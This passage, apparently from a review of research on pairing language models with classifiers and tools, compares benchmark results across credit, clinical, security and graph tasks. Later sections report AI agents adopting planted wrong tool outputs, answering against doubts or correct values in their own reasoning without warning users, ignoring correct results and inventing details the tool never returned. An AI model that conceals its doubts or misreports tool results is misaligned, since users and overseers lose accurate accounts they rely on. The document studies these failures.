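A classifier usually does worse on data unlike its training set, so a language model reviewing its output should have more errors to correct. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-context Learners*, tested this with SuperContext, a close variant of SuperICL. They trained the classifier, ELECTRA-large, on texts from one source and tested it on texts from others, for example training on film reviews and testing on product reviews. ChatGPT received the text, the classifier's label and its confidence, but no solved examples.

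Across 15 datasets, the average score was 66.67 for ChatGPT alone, 79.86 for the classifier alone and 80.05 for the two together. The combined system scored only 0.19 points higher than the classifier, even though the conditions favoured ChatGPT, and it did slightly worse than the classifier on two of the eight tasks. ChatGPT overruled 3.02% of the classifier's labels and was right in 57.88% of those cases.

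Without the confidence scores, the average fell to 78.43, below the classifier's own. The combined scores matched the classifier's to two decimal places on seven of the eight tasks, as they would if ChatGPT had copied every label, and fell by 10 points on the eighth, MNLI. Yang and colleagues also tried Llama 2, a small open model, which overruled 0.5% of the labels and was right in 52% of those cases. Its reported average was 2.2 points above the classifier's, with nearly all of the gain coming from one paraphrase task, but so few overrules are unlikely to explain a gain of that size.

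Language models have improved greatly since 2023. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the trained predictors from 24 language-processing papers with prompted language models. Prompting alone was good enough on about a quarter of the test sets, mostly those that required a single judgement with self-explanatory labels. Fine-tuning was still more accurate overall, particularly when there were many possible labels. GPT-3.5's low scores in the SuperICL table are therefore weak evidence of how current models perform on text. A stronger language model might be better at deciding when to overrule the classifier, but on tasks where it already matches the classifier, the builder may not need the classifier.

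### The credit-default study

Language models work best on text, but many deployed classifiers work on tables of numbers, such as a bank's customer records. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, August 2026) tested several ways of connecting a classifier and a language model on a public dataset of 30,000 credit card clients, 22.1% of whom defaulted on their next payment. Each client has 23 features, including credit limit, age, past bills and months of late repayment.

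Their main classifier was a random forest trained on 24,000 clients, which averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees. The language model was Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning switched off. It saw 12 solved examples, half of them defaulters, and then predicted a label and a probability of default for each new client. The researchers compared all the arrangements on the same 2,000 clients and computed AUROC from the stated probabilities.

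They connected the two models in three ways:

- **Imitation.** The prompt told the language model to act as a trained random forest, or listed the features the forest considered most important, or did both.
- **Prompt construction.** The forest chose what the prompt contained. In one version the language model saw only the forest's top eight features. In others it saw solved examples that the forest had found either hardest or easiest to classify.
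- **Passing on outputs.** The prompt gave the forest's probability and decision for every client, together with the top eight features. Another version added the outputs of two more classifiers. The researchers also tried the reverse, giving the language model's label and probability to the forest as extra features.

In the results below, recall is the share of defaulters that the system flagged. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged clients who defaulted, and is high only when both are high.

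| Arrangement | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest alone | 0.373 | 0.479 | 0.790 |
| Language model alone | 0.473 | 0.498 | 0.719 |
| Imitation (role and feature list) | 0.480 | 0.502 | 0.724 |
| Top eight features only | 0.543 | 0.529 | 0.723 |
| Hardest examples | 0.348 | 0.441 | 0.713 |
| Easiest examples | 0.403 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| Top eight features and forest's output | 0.491 | 0.524 | 0.782 |
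| Top eight features and three classifiers' outputs | 0.446 | 0.510 | 0.776 |

Instructing the language model to imitate the random forest made no significant difference in any version. A description of a random forest leaves out the thousands of numbers the forest learned from the data, so the instruction gave the language model little usable information. Dropping the 15 less important features raised recall and F1, while choosing the examples by difficulty lowered both.

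Showing the language model the forest's output clearly helped it rank clients, raising its AUROC from 0.719 to 0.782. Adding the outputs of the two extra classifiers didn't improve the ranking further, probably because all three had learned much the same thing from the same features. Datta and Prahallad did not measure calibration for any setup.

They recommend the version with the forest's output because it ranks clients about as well as the forest and catches more defaulters. The forest's AUROC was still higher by 0.008, a statistically significant difference. The published figures imply that the forest flagged about 247 clients, 165 of them correctly, and the layered system flagged about 386, 217 of them correctly. The language model's changes caught 52 more defaulters but wrongly flagged 87 more reliable clients, which lowered accuracy from 82.1% to about 80.3%.

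That exchange is worthwhile if missing a defaulter is more than 1.7 times as bad as flagging a reliable client. But a lender with those priorities could lower the forest's threshold instead, and the study does not compare the two systems at the same false positive rate. It does test a similar remedy in a side experiment, where a forest trained to give more weight to defaulters reached an F1 of 0.538 on 6,000 clients without a language model. The layered system reached 0.524 on the smaller test set of 2,000. The ordinary forest did worse on the larger set, so an easier test doesn't explain the difference. The language model probably had mostly the same effect as lowering the threshold.

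Giving the language model's probability to the forest as an input is a clearer test of whether the language model had anything to add. That probability ranked as the forest's most important input, yet the forest's recall, F1 and AUROC did not change significantly. The language model based its estimate on eight of the 23 features that the forest already used, so it gave the forest no new facts. The researchers point out that a language model with other information, such as free text, might do better. They used one language model, one dataset and one draw of examples for each arrangement, so the smaller differences in the table could easily change in another run.

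### How language models alone compare with trained models on tables

If the language model is much worse than the classifier at making predictions from a table, its reading of that table is seldom a good reason to overrule the classifier. The gap was large in *REACT-LLM*, a clinical benchmark in which Wang, You and colleagues (2025) compared 15 language models with six kinds of trained model. The models predicted seven outcomes for intensive-care patients from their diagnoses, drugs, vital signs and laboratory results.

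For death in hospital, the best trained model had an AUROC of 0.91 and the best language model 0.87. The figures were 0.82 and 0.69 for sepsis, and 0.73 and 0.52 for readmission within 30 days, where most of the language models ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Across all seven outcomes and two measures of ranking, a language model beat the best trained model only once, by a small margin. The language models dated from 2024 and 2025 and saw no solved examples in this comparison, while the trained models learned from 6,600 patients. But the trained models ran with default settings, so a hospital could probably improve them.

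On these figures, a language model that overruled a readmission classifier based on its own reading of the table would be changing results almost at random. Its predictions of death in hospital do have some value, and a stacked model could give them a suitable weight.

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) looked for the cause of the gap using a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the full training table and the test cases in a single prompt, without tools. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common class and 1 matches the best trained model, it averaged 0.42 over 11 datasets. Neither rounding the numbers nor asking for fewer predictions at a time helped. They traced the gap to the number of columns. When they spread the same information over more columns, the language model got worse, while eight conventional methods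 held steady or improved. With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class.

In another of their tests, one column contained the correct answer, and the language model found it among as many as 60 columns and copied it almost perfectly. A language model in a layered system will therefore probably read a classifier's score correctly from a wide table, but its own check of that score against the other columns may be of very little use. This may also be why cutting the credit data from 23 features to eight helped.

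The gap narrows when labelled cases are scarce. In *LLM4CKD*, Kabir and Munira (2026) compared small language models with trained models at screening for early kidney disease, using data on 284 adults in Bangladesh. With 4 to 32 labelled examples, the language models often matched or beat the trained models. As the training data grew, the trained models improved more consistently. A hospital with only a few dozen labelled cases has a weak classifier, so a language model that overrules it is more likely to help.

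### A break-even test on 19 tables

*Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts needed for the break-even test on 19 datasets from medicine, finance, industry and other fields. Its classifier labels each case by a vote of the eight most similar training cases, with closer cases counting for more. Four language models each received the same eight cases and their labels but not the result of the vote, so they could not overrule it in the strict sense. The study shows how often a language model judging the same evidence would correct the classifier's wrong labels or replace its correct ones with wrong ones.

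The vote was right in 85.5% of cases on average, so the break-even ratio is 5.9. The rates below are calculated from the averages over the 19 datasets.

| Language model | Errors fixed (*f*) | Right results broken (*b*) | *f*/*b* | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 4.0% | 5.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 6.6% | 3.9 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 25% | 6.6% | 3.9 | −2.0 |
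| Qwen3 8B | 25% | 8.4% | 3.0 | −3.5 |

All four models fell short, though Gemma 3 27B came close enough to count as a tie. They corrected similar shares of errors, between 22% and 26%, and differed mainly in how many correct results they made wrong. The best model corrected the fewest errors. A builder choosing a language model would learn more from how often it makes correct results wrong than from examples of the mistakes it can catch.

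The averages also hide gains on some datasets. On a car-rating dataset, Gemma 3 27B corrected 56% of the classifier's errors and changed 3% of its correct results to wrong ones, raising accuracy from 90.2% to 93.1%. On a diabetes dataset, it lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 68.3%.

The split among the eight neighbours works much like a confidence score. When they divided four to four, three of the language models did better than the vote, with Gemma 3 27B ahead by 3.6 points, while Qwen3 8B did worse. When five, six or seven neighbours agreed, all four language models did worse than the vote. We would expect this pattern if borderline cases have a lower break-even ratio. All four are fairly small open models, and larger ones may do better.

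### Security alerts, fraud and forecasting

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a more recent model, Gemini 4, on security alerts from a simulated large-company computer network. The simulation included known attacks and harmless activity that looks like them. A conventional detector combined weak signals into alerts, and the language model could close any alert it judged harmless. The model received up to 25 of the underlying events for each alert, along with background on the people and devices involved.

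Over a day and a half, the detector alone caught 39 of 73 attacks, with 32.7 false alarms a day. Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to 3.3 a day. It also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that included part of an attack, which left 12 of the 39 detected attacks with no alert. The share of alerts that were genuine rose from 57% to 88%, while the share of attacks caught fell from 53% to 37%.

The language model removed about 44 false alarms but also caused 12 attacks to be missed. That trade is worthwhile only if a missed attack is less than about four times as bad as a false alarm, and few security teams would accept that ratio. A better detector may be an easier way to reduce false alarms. In separate runs on a different simulated network, a detector that also traced risk between linked accounts and devices caught 65% of attacks with at most one false alarm a day, without a language model. The attacks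 in the two sets of runs differed, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

Direct comparisons are harder to find in fraud detection. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of the field, notes that studies which put a language model close to the fraud decision report the model's score on the task but offer little evidence about the whole pipeline. At eBay, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a fraud detector with and without help from language models in *Patching the Blind Spots*, but the models wrote extra rules for the detector and did not judge each transaction. With rules from three language models combined, the system caught 2.26% more fraud on average at the same precision. The benefit from any single model varied widely, and a model that helped on one dataset could do harm on another.

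*The Forecast Critic* (2025) had language models look at charts of forecasts for quantities such as product sales and judge whether each forecast was reasonable. On artificial data, they detected errors with an F1 above 0.8, slightly below that of human experts. The experiment measured only whether they could spot a bad forecast. To improve a forecast, a language model would also have to supply a better number, and in the forecasting trials with market prices, language models' adjustments did no better than a fixed blend.

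*AI-Driven Prediction of Cancer Pain Episodes* (Zhuang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had a language model read the free-text clinical notes and medication records of lung cancer patients, but only when the classifier was uncertain about them. For predictions 48 hours ahead, the share of pain episodes caught rose from 83.0% to 93.6%, while the false positive rate rose only from 12.3% to 13.7%. The study included just 266 patients, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but false positives rose far less than in the credit study, where the language model had nothing new to read.

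## Adopting a tool's output when it is wrong

In the SuperICL and credit-default tests, the application put the classifier's output into every prompt, whereas an agent calls the classifier as a tool. Three studies from 2026 measure how readily language models adopt a tool's result, including when it is wrong. They also provide some evidence on how often the agent could have recognized the error.

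### A graph classifier as the tool

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave an agent a trained classifier and measured how often the agent simply copied the classifier's output. The agent had to sort research papers into 40 subject categories, using a collection of 169,000 papers connected by citations. The classifier was a graph neural network, which labelled each paper by combining information about that paper with information about the papers connected to it by a citation. The researchers did not change the network after training it.

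The agent could make three kinds of call to the network. One returned the paper's predicted category with a confidence score. Another returned an anomaly score; according to the tool's description, a higher score meant the network was more likely to be wrong about the paper. The third returned the estimated probability of a link between the paper and a neighbour.

The experiment had four arms:

- the agent with the graph network as its tool;
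- the agent with a simple lookup tool instead, which listed up to ten neighbouring papers and gave the categories of those in the training data;
- the graph network alone;
- the agent with no tool, working only from the paper's title and abstract.

A paper's neighbours are a good guide to its category only if most of them are in the same category. Local homophily is the share of neighbours that are. The researchers split the test papers into low (below 0.3), middle and high (0.7 or more) homophily, but the agent never saw a paper's homophily. The table shows results in percent for Qwen2.5 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

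| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network alone | 30 | 44 | 71 |
| Agent with graph network | 29 | 44 | 71 |
| Agent with neighbour lookup | 13 | 40 | 81 |
| Agent with no tool | 16 | 20 | 42 |
| Best available answer for each paper | 41 | 62 | 93 |
| Agreement between agent and graph network | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.2 |

The agent gave the same answer as the graph network 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, so their accuracy was nearly identical. In 83% of queries, it made only one of the six calls it was allowed. It used the label without checking the anomaly score.

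Larger models adopted the graph network's output more often. Agreement with it rose from 0.60 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.97 at 3 billion and 0.98 at 7 billion. A model with half a billion parameters could hardly call the tool at all. The 1.5-billion-parameter model disagreed with the network more often, but this didn't make it more accurate. It scored 12 to 28 points below the network, and the larger models were more accurate because they copied the network more.

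### What the agent gave up

Wang and Vemuri measured how much adoption hurt performance using the oracle gap, the shortfall from the best available answers. At low, middle and high homophily, the gap was 12, 18 and 22 points for the 7B model and 9, 18 and 12 points for the 3B model. The gap at high homophily was larger for the 7B model because it made better use of the neighbour lookup, reaching 81% accuracy with it on those papers, compared with 71% for the graph network.

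These gaps overstate the agent's own mistakes. The agent with the graph network didn't have the lookup tool, so it could not have given the lookup's answers. Apart from the network, its main evidence was the title and abstract, and answers based on those alone were much less accurate than the network's in every group, so adopting the network's label was a good default. The agent neglected the anomaly score, but Wang and Vemuri don't report how well that score predicts the network's errors, so checking it might not have helped much.

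A gate outside the language model could choose between the two tools instead. A simple version used the neighbour lookup when the neighbours' known categories agreed enough, and the graph network otherwise. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% at high homophily, but fell from 29% to 18% at low homophily and from 44% to 41% in the middle. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 48.1% to 47.5%. The first of the five runs had shown an overall gain of 7 points, so relying on that run alone would have been misleading.

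A gate that learned from four features, including the network's confidence, did no better than a simple threshold. The researchers estimated that any gate using those features could close at most a sixth to a third of the oracle gap. The features available when the system has to choose apparently don't contain enough information to close the rest. Gates can work where errors are easier to predict. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a learned gate passed 7% of cases from a classifier of clinical text to a language model. The language model was right in 89% of those cases, although it was weaker than the classifier overall.

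The near-total adoption is partly specific to the Qwen family. With the same tool and an English version of the prompt, Mistral 7B agreed with the graph network 53% of the time and OLMo 2 7B 60% of the time. Disagreeing lowered their scores to 32% and 36%, compared with the network's 49%. All these models are small by 2026 standards, and the prompt told the agent to call tools for evidence before answering. That instruction explains why the agent called the network, but not why it so rarely departed from the result. In a second test, on Wikipedia articles about computer science, Qwen2.5 7B again agreed with the network 96% to 100% of the time.

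### Planted errors in search, summaries and code

The graph network made its own natural mistakes. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted errors instead, so that they knew exactly what was wrong with each result. They tested 14 models with three tools, and corrupted each tool's output in a plausible way:

- **Web search.** Models answered 418 factual questions. An editing model rewrote the search results to support a real but wrong answer, such as naming the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz as the current one.
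- **A sub-agent.** This is a second language model that takes on part of a job, here summarising a paper or novel. The researchers replaced one main claim in its summary with a false one. In a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, they wrote that it uses convolution instead of attention.
- **A code executor.** Models solved 300 arithmetic problems by running short programs. The researchers scaled every number in the output up or down by a factor of up to two, and flipped the sign in half of the problems.

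The adoption rate is how often the wrong content ended up in the final answer. The displacement rate is the same rate, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models, in percent.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
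| Sub-agent | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code executor | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Models adopted less plausible errors less often, but they still adopted some. When the search results contained an answer from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, models adopted it 12.6% of the time. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers 36.9% of the time. In the arithmetic problems, they adopted 56% of wrong results with the correct sign and 15% of those with the sign reversed.

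Models differed most in how often they adopted wrong outputs on arithmetic. GPT-5.4 nano solved 94% of the problems unaided, yet wrong tool outputs displaced 60% of its correct answers. They displaced under 5% for Muse Glimmer 30B, which was about as good at arithmetic. With search, however, wrong outputs displaced 59% of Muse's correct answers, which was no better than average, so resistance to one tool's errors does not reliably predict resistance to another's.

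The researchers also ran the search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, using 90 of the questions. Adoption rates were between 49% and 59%, and displacement rates were between 33% and 40%. The displacement rates are rough because each is based on one attempt per question and few correct answers. Claude Sonnet 5's rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 55%.

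Two design details probably raise these rates. In the search test, the editing model removed the correct answer from the results of every search, so a model that searched again found nothing to contradict the planted answer. In the arithmetic test, the prompt included an instruction to use the tool to solve the problem. Six of the models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when they came from the tool, but only 1.8% when the same numbers were in the user's message and there was no tool. For search results and summaries, adoption hardly changed when the same content came from the user.

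Search and summaries are closer to a classifier than a calculator is. A language model can redo a calculation, but it usually can't redo a classifier's analysis of an X-ray, just as it can't check a summary of a document it hasn't read.

### Doubts that did not reach the answer

A model may adopt a wrong result without detecting a problem, or it may detect one and adopt the result anyway. Two Qwen3 models often did the latter, judging by their written reasoning. In the arithmetic runs where they adopted a wrong number, their reasoning mentioned some conflict 88% and 96% of the time, though this could be as minor as a remark about rounding. The reasoning contained the correct value in 73% of these runs for one model and 64% for the other.

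The models rarely warned the user about the tool. The smaller Qwen3 model gave no warning in any of its 355 wrong answers, and the larger one gave a warning in 12 of 173. Across all 14 models, about 4% of the answers that adopted corrupted search or code results included a warning, and most of those warnings came from Muse.

Mentions of conflicts appeared much less often with two small GPT-5.4 models, in 4% and 14% of the arithmetic runs. However, OpenAI releases only summaries of these models' reasoning, so the full reasoning may have included doubts that the summaries left out.

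Yang and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) of three models just after the tool's result arrived. The classifier separated correct results from corrupted ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99, even though the models had accepted both kinds. The researchers found no dependable way to make the models act on this difference. They tried shifting the activations in the direction associated with corrupted results. On 100 problems, a small shift cut Qwen3 30B's adoption of wrong results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy from 23% to 29%. The other two models gained little or nothing, and a large shift lowered Qwen's accuracy with a correct tool from 100% to 10%.

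### Prompts and reliability labels

Yang and colleagues tested three added instructions on six models: to compare the tool's result with what the model already knew, to run a different check if the two conflicted, and to report any conflict to the user. The table shows each instruction's effect, in percent, on accuracy when the tool was right and on adoption of its result when it was wrong.

| Instruction | Search: accuracy, tool right | Search: adoption, tool wrong | Code: accuracy, tool right | Code: adoption, tool wrong |
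|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 75.4 | 99.8 | 40.2 |
| Compare | 90.9 | 67.6 | 100.0 | 31.2 |
| Verify | 94.2 | 70.0 | 99.9 | 30.4 |
| Disclose | 93.3 | 72.0 | 99.9 | 38.6 |

The instruction to verify is the best of the three, because it reduced adoption without a measurable loss when the tool was right. With the sub-agent, it lowered adoption from 39.0% to 35.2% and slightly raised accuracy. It might have a larger effect in search in real use, where a second search can find the correct answer.

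In search, the instruction to compare lowered adoption of wrong results by 5.3 points, but it also lowered accuracy when the results were correct by 3.3 points, on questions where the two conditions can be matched. Even if every avoided adoption became a correct answer, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if the search results were wrong more than about 38% of the time. With the instruction, Qwen3 30B lost 19 points of accuracy when the search results were correct.

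Labels on the tool's output had less effect. The researchers marked wrong search results as having high or low reliability and told the models to take this into account. On average, the models adopted 74.9% of the wrong results labeled "high", 70.3% of those labeled "low" and 75.4% of those with no label. With numerical labels of 0.95 and 0.10, they adopted 73.7% and 71.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. No label had a clear effect without the instruction to consider it. A builder who adds "this classifier is often wrong" to a tool's description should therefore test whether it changes the language model's answers.

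### Separating good adoption from bad

A model may have a high adoption rate because it follows tools sensibly or because it follows them blindly. To tell these apart, an experiment has to vary whether the tool is right and whether the model's own answer is right. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) did this with 542 factual questions and five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model first answered from memory, then received the same question with a tool result that the researchers had made either correct or incorrect, which gives four cases.

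| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's own answer right** | Give the shared answer | Keep the model's own answer |
| **Model's own answer wrong** | Follow the tool | Reject both and tell the user |

One question was who played Colonel Sherman T. Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. The model correctly answered Harry Morgan from memory. The tool then returned McLean Stevenson, who played a different commanding officer in the series, and the model changed its answer to match.

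Four of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests. They followed the tool at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong. When only the tool was right, they followed it in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases. When only their own answer was right, they kept it in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases. A model with 70 billion parameters did a little better, keeping 21% of its correct answers and following the tool in 96% of the cases where the tool was correct.

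The exact figures depend on how the instructions are worded, so a rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another. Across three versions of the instructions, with the same questions, the share of correct answers a model kept varied by 7 to 15 percentage points, and Qwen2.5 7B went from first place to last.

Varlamov and colleagues then tried to train the models to choose better. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the desired answer, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The training examples included equal numbers of right and wrong tool results, so a model couldn't succeed by always trusting or always distrusting the tool. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, on questions not used in training. A dash means no statistically clear change.

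| Model | Method | Correct answers kept when the tool was wrong | Correct tools followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | +14.3 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preference | +5.8 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | Supervised | +17.0 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Preference | +9.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised | – | +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Preference | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | Supervised | +41.8 | −27.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Preference | +6.0 | −4.5 |

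Llama and Gemma became better at telling when to keep their own answer, but after supervised fine-tuning they still gave up about seven in ten of their correct answers when the tool was wrong. Mistral mostly learned to distrust tools in general. Supervised fine-tuning made Qwen follow tools more, whether the tools were right or wrong.

Most of the training also made models less likely to say that they couldn't answer, which is the right response when a tool returns only an error message and the model has no reliable answer. In that situation, Mistral said so 74% of the time before supervised fine-tuning and 16% afterwards, and the rate fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and method. Larger models also have trouble holding back. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 leading models on pairs of similar tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that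 it should decline or query. The best model handled both tasks correctly in only 59.5% of pairs.

### When adopting a wrong result is a mistake

A model that adopts a wrong result has not necessarily reasoned badly, since the tool may still have been the better bet. Let *t* be the share of questions the tool gets right and *m* the share the language model gets right alone. If their errors are unrelated and exactly one of them is right, then

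odds that the tool is the one that is right = *t*/(1 − *t*) × (1 − *m*)/*m*

In MemToC, Llama 3.1 8B answered 162 questions correctly from memory and 378 incorrectly, so *m* is 30%. When it disagrees with a tool that is right 90% of the time, the odds are 21 to 1 in the tool's favour. The average model in the arithmetic test was right 85% of the time, so its odds with the same tool are about 1.5 to 1. An agent with no other information should side with the tool in both cases. The experiments show what happens when the tool is wrong and the model is right, and they contain far more of these conflicts than normal use would.

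The same reasoning applies to attempts to make a model more sceptical. When one of Varlamov and colleagues' prompts told Llama to trust its own knowledge when it was confident, Llama kept 50.6% of its correct answers instead of 9.3%, but followed the tool only 79.4% of the time when the tool was correct, instead of 87.8%. At those rates, with a tool that is right 90% of the time, and leaving aside the questions where the model and the tool agree, the prompt would save about 7 correct answers in 540 questions and lose about 29. It would help only if the tool were wrong more than about 32% of the time.

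A correct answer from memory may also be little more than a guess. The MemToC prompt made models give their best guess, however unsure they were. In a pilot that let Qwen2.5 7B say it didn't know, it declined to answer 104 of 107 questions. It is reasonable for a model to give up such an answer when a database disagrees. Yang and colleagues' highest displacement rate, 92%, has a similar explanation. It comes from multiple-choice questions about long documents that the models hadn't read. They averaged 40% without help and 99% with accurate reports from a sub-agent, so they had good reason to rely on the reports, but they had no way to spot a false one.

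In other cases the model is clearly mistaken, because it had better evidence and didn't use it. For example, it may work out the correct sum in its reasoning and then give the user a different number, or give "11" as a person's name. By the same standard, adopting a wrong classifier output of "pneumonia, 0.82" is a mistake only if the notes contain strong evidence against it.

Applying rates from planted errors to a real classifier is also a problem, because researchers plant errors in easy and hard questions alike, whereas a classifier's own errors tend to fall on hard cases, which the second judge may also get wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the second judges were human pathologists. They made 5,264 diagnoses with a classifier's prediction on screen, and the prediction was wrong in 120 of them. The final diagnosis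 matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120 (78%), but that figure overstates how often the classifier misled the pathologists, because in 81 of the 93 their diagnosis without the classifier had already been wrong. In the other 12, they changed a correct diagnosis to match the wrong prediction. Across all the cases, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right.

Planted errors can also be too easy to spot. In an early version of MemToC, many of the wrong answers were implausible. When the researchers replaced them with more believable ones, the models repeated wrong tool results 15 to 22 points more often. A classifier's natural mistakes are often believable, such as mistaking heart failure for pneumonia. Language models could therefore adopt a real classifier's errors more often than in these tests, even if fewer of those errors replace a correct answer.

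The most direct check is to measure displacement with a specialist model's own errors. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) did this for faults in industrial equipment. In 99 cases, a language model's unaided diagnosis was right and the specialist's was wrong. After seeing the specialist's output, the language models changed 15 of these correct diagnoses to wrong ones (15.2%), and in 14 of the 15 they gave the specialist's wrong label. That is well below the displacement rates with planted errors, but the specialist made only 25 distinct errors, so the rate could be quite different with another specialist. The language models more often made the opposite mistake, failing to use the specialist's result when it was right and their own diagnosis was wrong.

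A builder can also measure this rate by asking the language model for its own answer before showing it the classifier's output. This order may itself make the model less likely to adopt a wrong output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies language models that audit code, notes that people rely less on a machine's advice if they have to decide before they see it. It also separates two kinds of error that people make with such advice: following it when it is wrong, and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The planted errors mainly test whether the model follows wrong advice. A chest X-ray classifier that returns no findings for a patient with pneumonia could lead the model to miss the disease, since the model would have no wrong label to question.

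## Overruling a tool's output when it is right

Language models also overrule correct tool outputs. Researchers have found this in maths, in professional look-up tasks and in fault classification, where a language model reasons over a classifier's output.

### Correct results that maths models ignored

In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models that solve maths problems by reasoning in text and writing short Python programs. A code runner executes each program and adds its output to the text, and the model continues from there. The researchers used a language model to check more than 32,000 solutions for contradictions between a model's reasoning and the output of its code.

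Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers contained a contradiction between the model's reasoning and the code's output. In over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning, sometimes when the code was right. This failure, labelled "Tool Ignored", accounted for at least 15% of errors for each of four models on each of four test sets.

One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve *y* = ½*x*² − 9. The squared distance to a point on the curve is *x*² + (½*x*² − 9)². It is smallest when *x*² = 16, where *y* is −1 and the squared distance is 16 + 1 = 17. The model's code returned 17, but the model answered 18, the value it had reached in its own reasoning.

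Several of the models got about 55% of problems right. If such a model's code had already produced the correct result for 15% of the problems it got wrong, rejecting those results lowered its accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points. However, these shares describe only wrong answers, so they leave out the times when a model was right to reject its code's output. Rejecting it can be right because the model writes the program itself, and if it has misread the problem, the program will solve the wrong problem even if it runs correctly.

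### A remedy based on confidence in the code

Xu and colleagues' remedy requires no further training. It works while the model is writing its solution:

1. A monitoring program pauses the model when the code's output is about to appear, and extracts the code that the model has just written.
2. For each token (a word or fragment) in the code, it takes the highest probability that the model gave to any candidate at that position. It combines these *n* probabilities into one confidence score, their geometric mean: *C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(1/*n*).
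3. It compares *C* with a threshold of 0.96.
4. If *C* reaches the threshold, it inserts a sentence, worded as the model's own thought, expressing great confidence in the code and telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, the sentence expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or reconsidering the reasoning. The model then carries on.

A few doubtful tokens can change the instruction. In a 50-token program where the model gives most tokens a probability of 0.99, four tokens at 0.70 produce a score of 0.963, so the model is told to trust the result. A fifth token at 0.70 lowers the score to 0.956, and the model is told to rethink.

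The method assumes that a model writes code more confidently after sound reasoning. To check this, the researchers had another model grade the reasoning that preceded each program, and the grades rose with the first model's confidence in its code.

Average accuracy on five maths test sets rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points for the eight models tested. SimpleTIR-7B improved by 16.6 points on the Minerva test set but by only 1.1 to 3.3 points on each of the others. Accuracy dropped when the threshold was so low that the models always accepted the code's result, or so high that they always had to rethink. Thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about equally well.

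The method doesn't transfer directly to a classifier. A request to a classifier may contain little more than the name of an image file, so the model's confidence in writing the request is almost no guide to whether the result is right. The classifier's own confidence score is the nearest equivalent. Xu and colleagues tested only code and open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

### Ignoring a result, skipping the tool and inventing output

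A model may answer wrongly because it ignored the tool's result, never called the tool, or added invented details. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these failures with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool. The tool returns a prepared value that differs from what the model probably remembers, such as a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. The other 250 are control questions that the model should answer without a tool.

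The model first decides whether to call a tool. The application then returns the prepared value and switches off further calls, and the model writes its answer. Each answer to a task that needs a tool gets one of four labels:

- **Skipped:** the model made no working call. Typing something that looks like a call into the answer doesn't count.
- **Invented:** the model called the tool, but its answer includes details such as statistics or dates that the tool did not return.
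- **Ignored:** the model called the tool, but its answer gives a different value or omits the returned one.
- **Clean:** the model called the tool and reported its result faithfully.

A rule-based program and two language models each choose a label, and the majority decides. The table shows the results for six of the 19 models and the average for all 19, as percentages of the tasks that needed a tool.

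| Model | Clean | Skipped | Ignored | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 |
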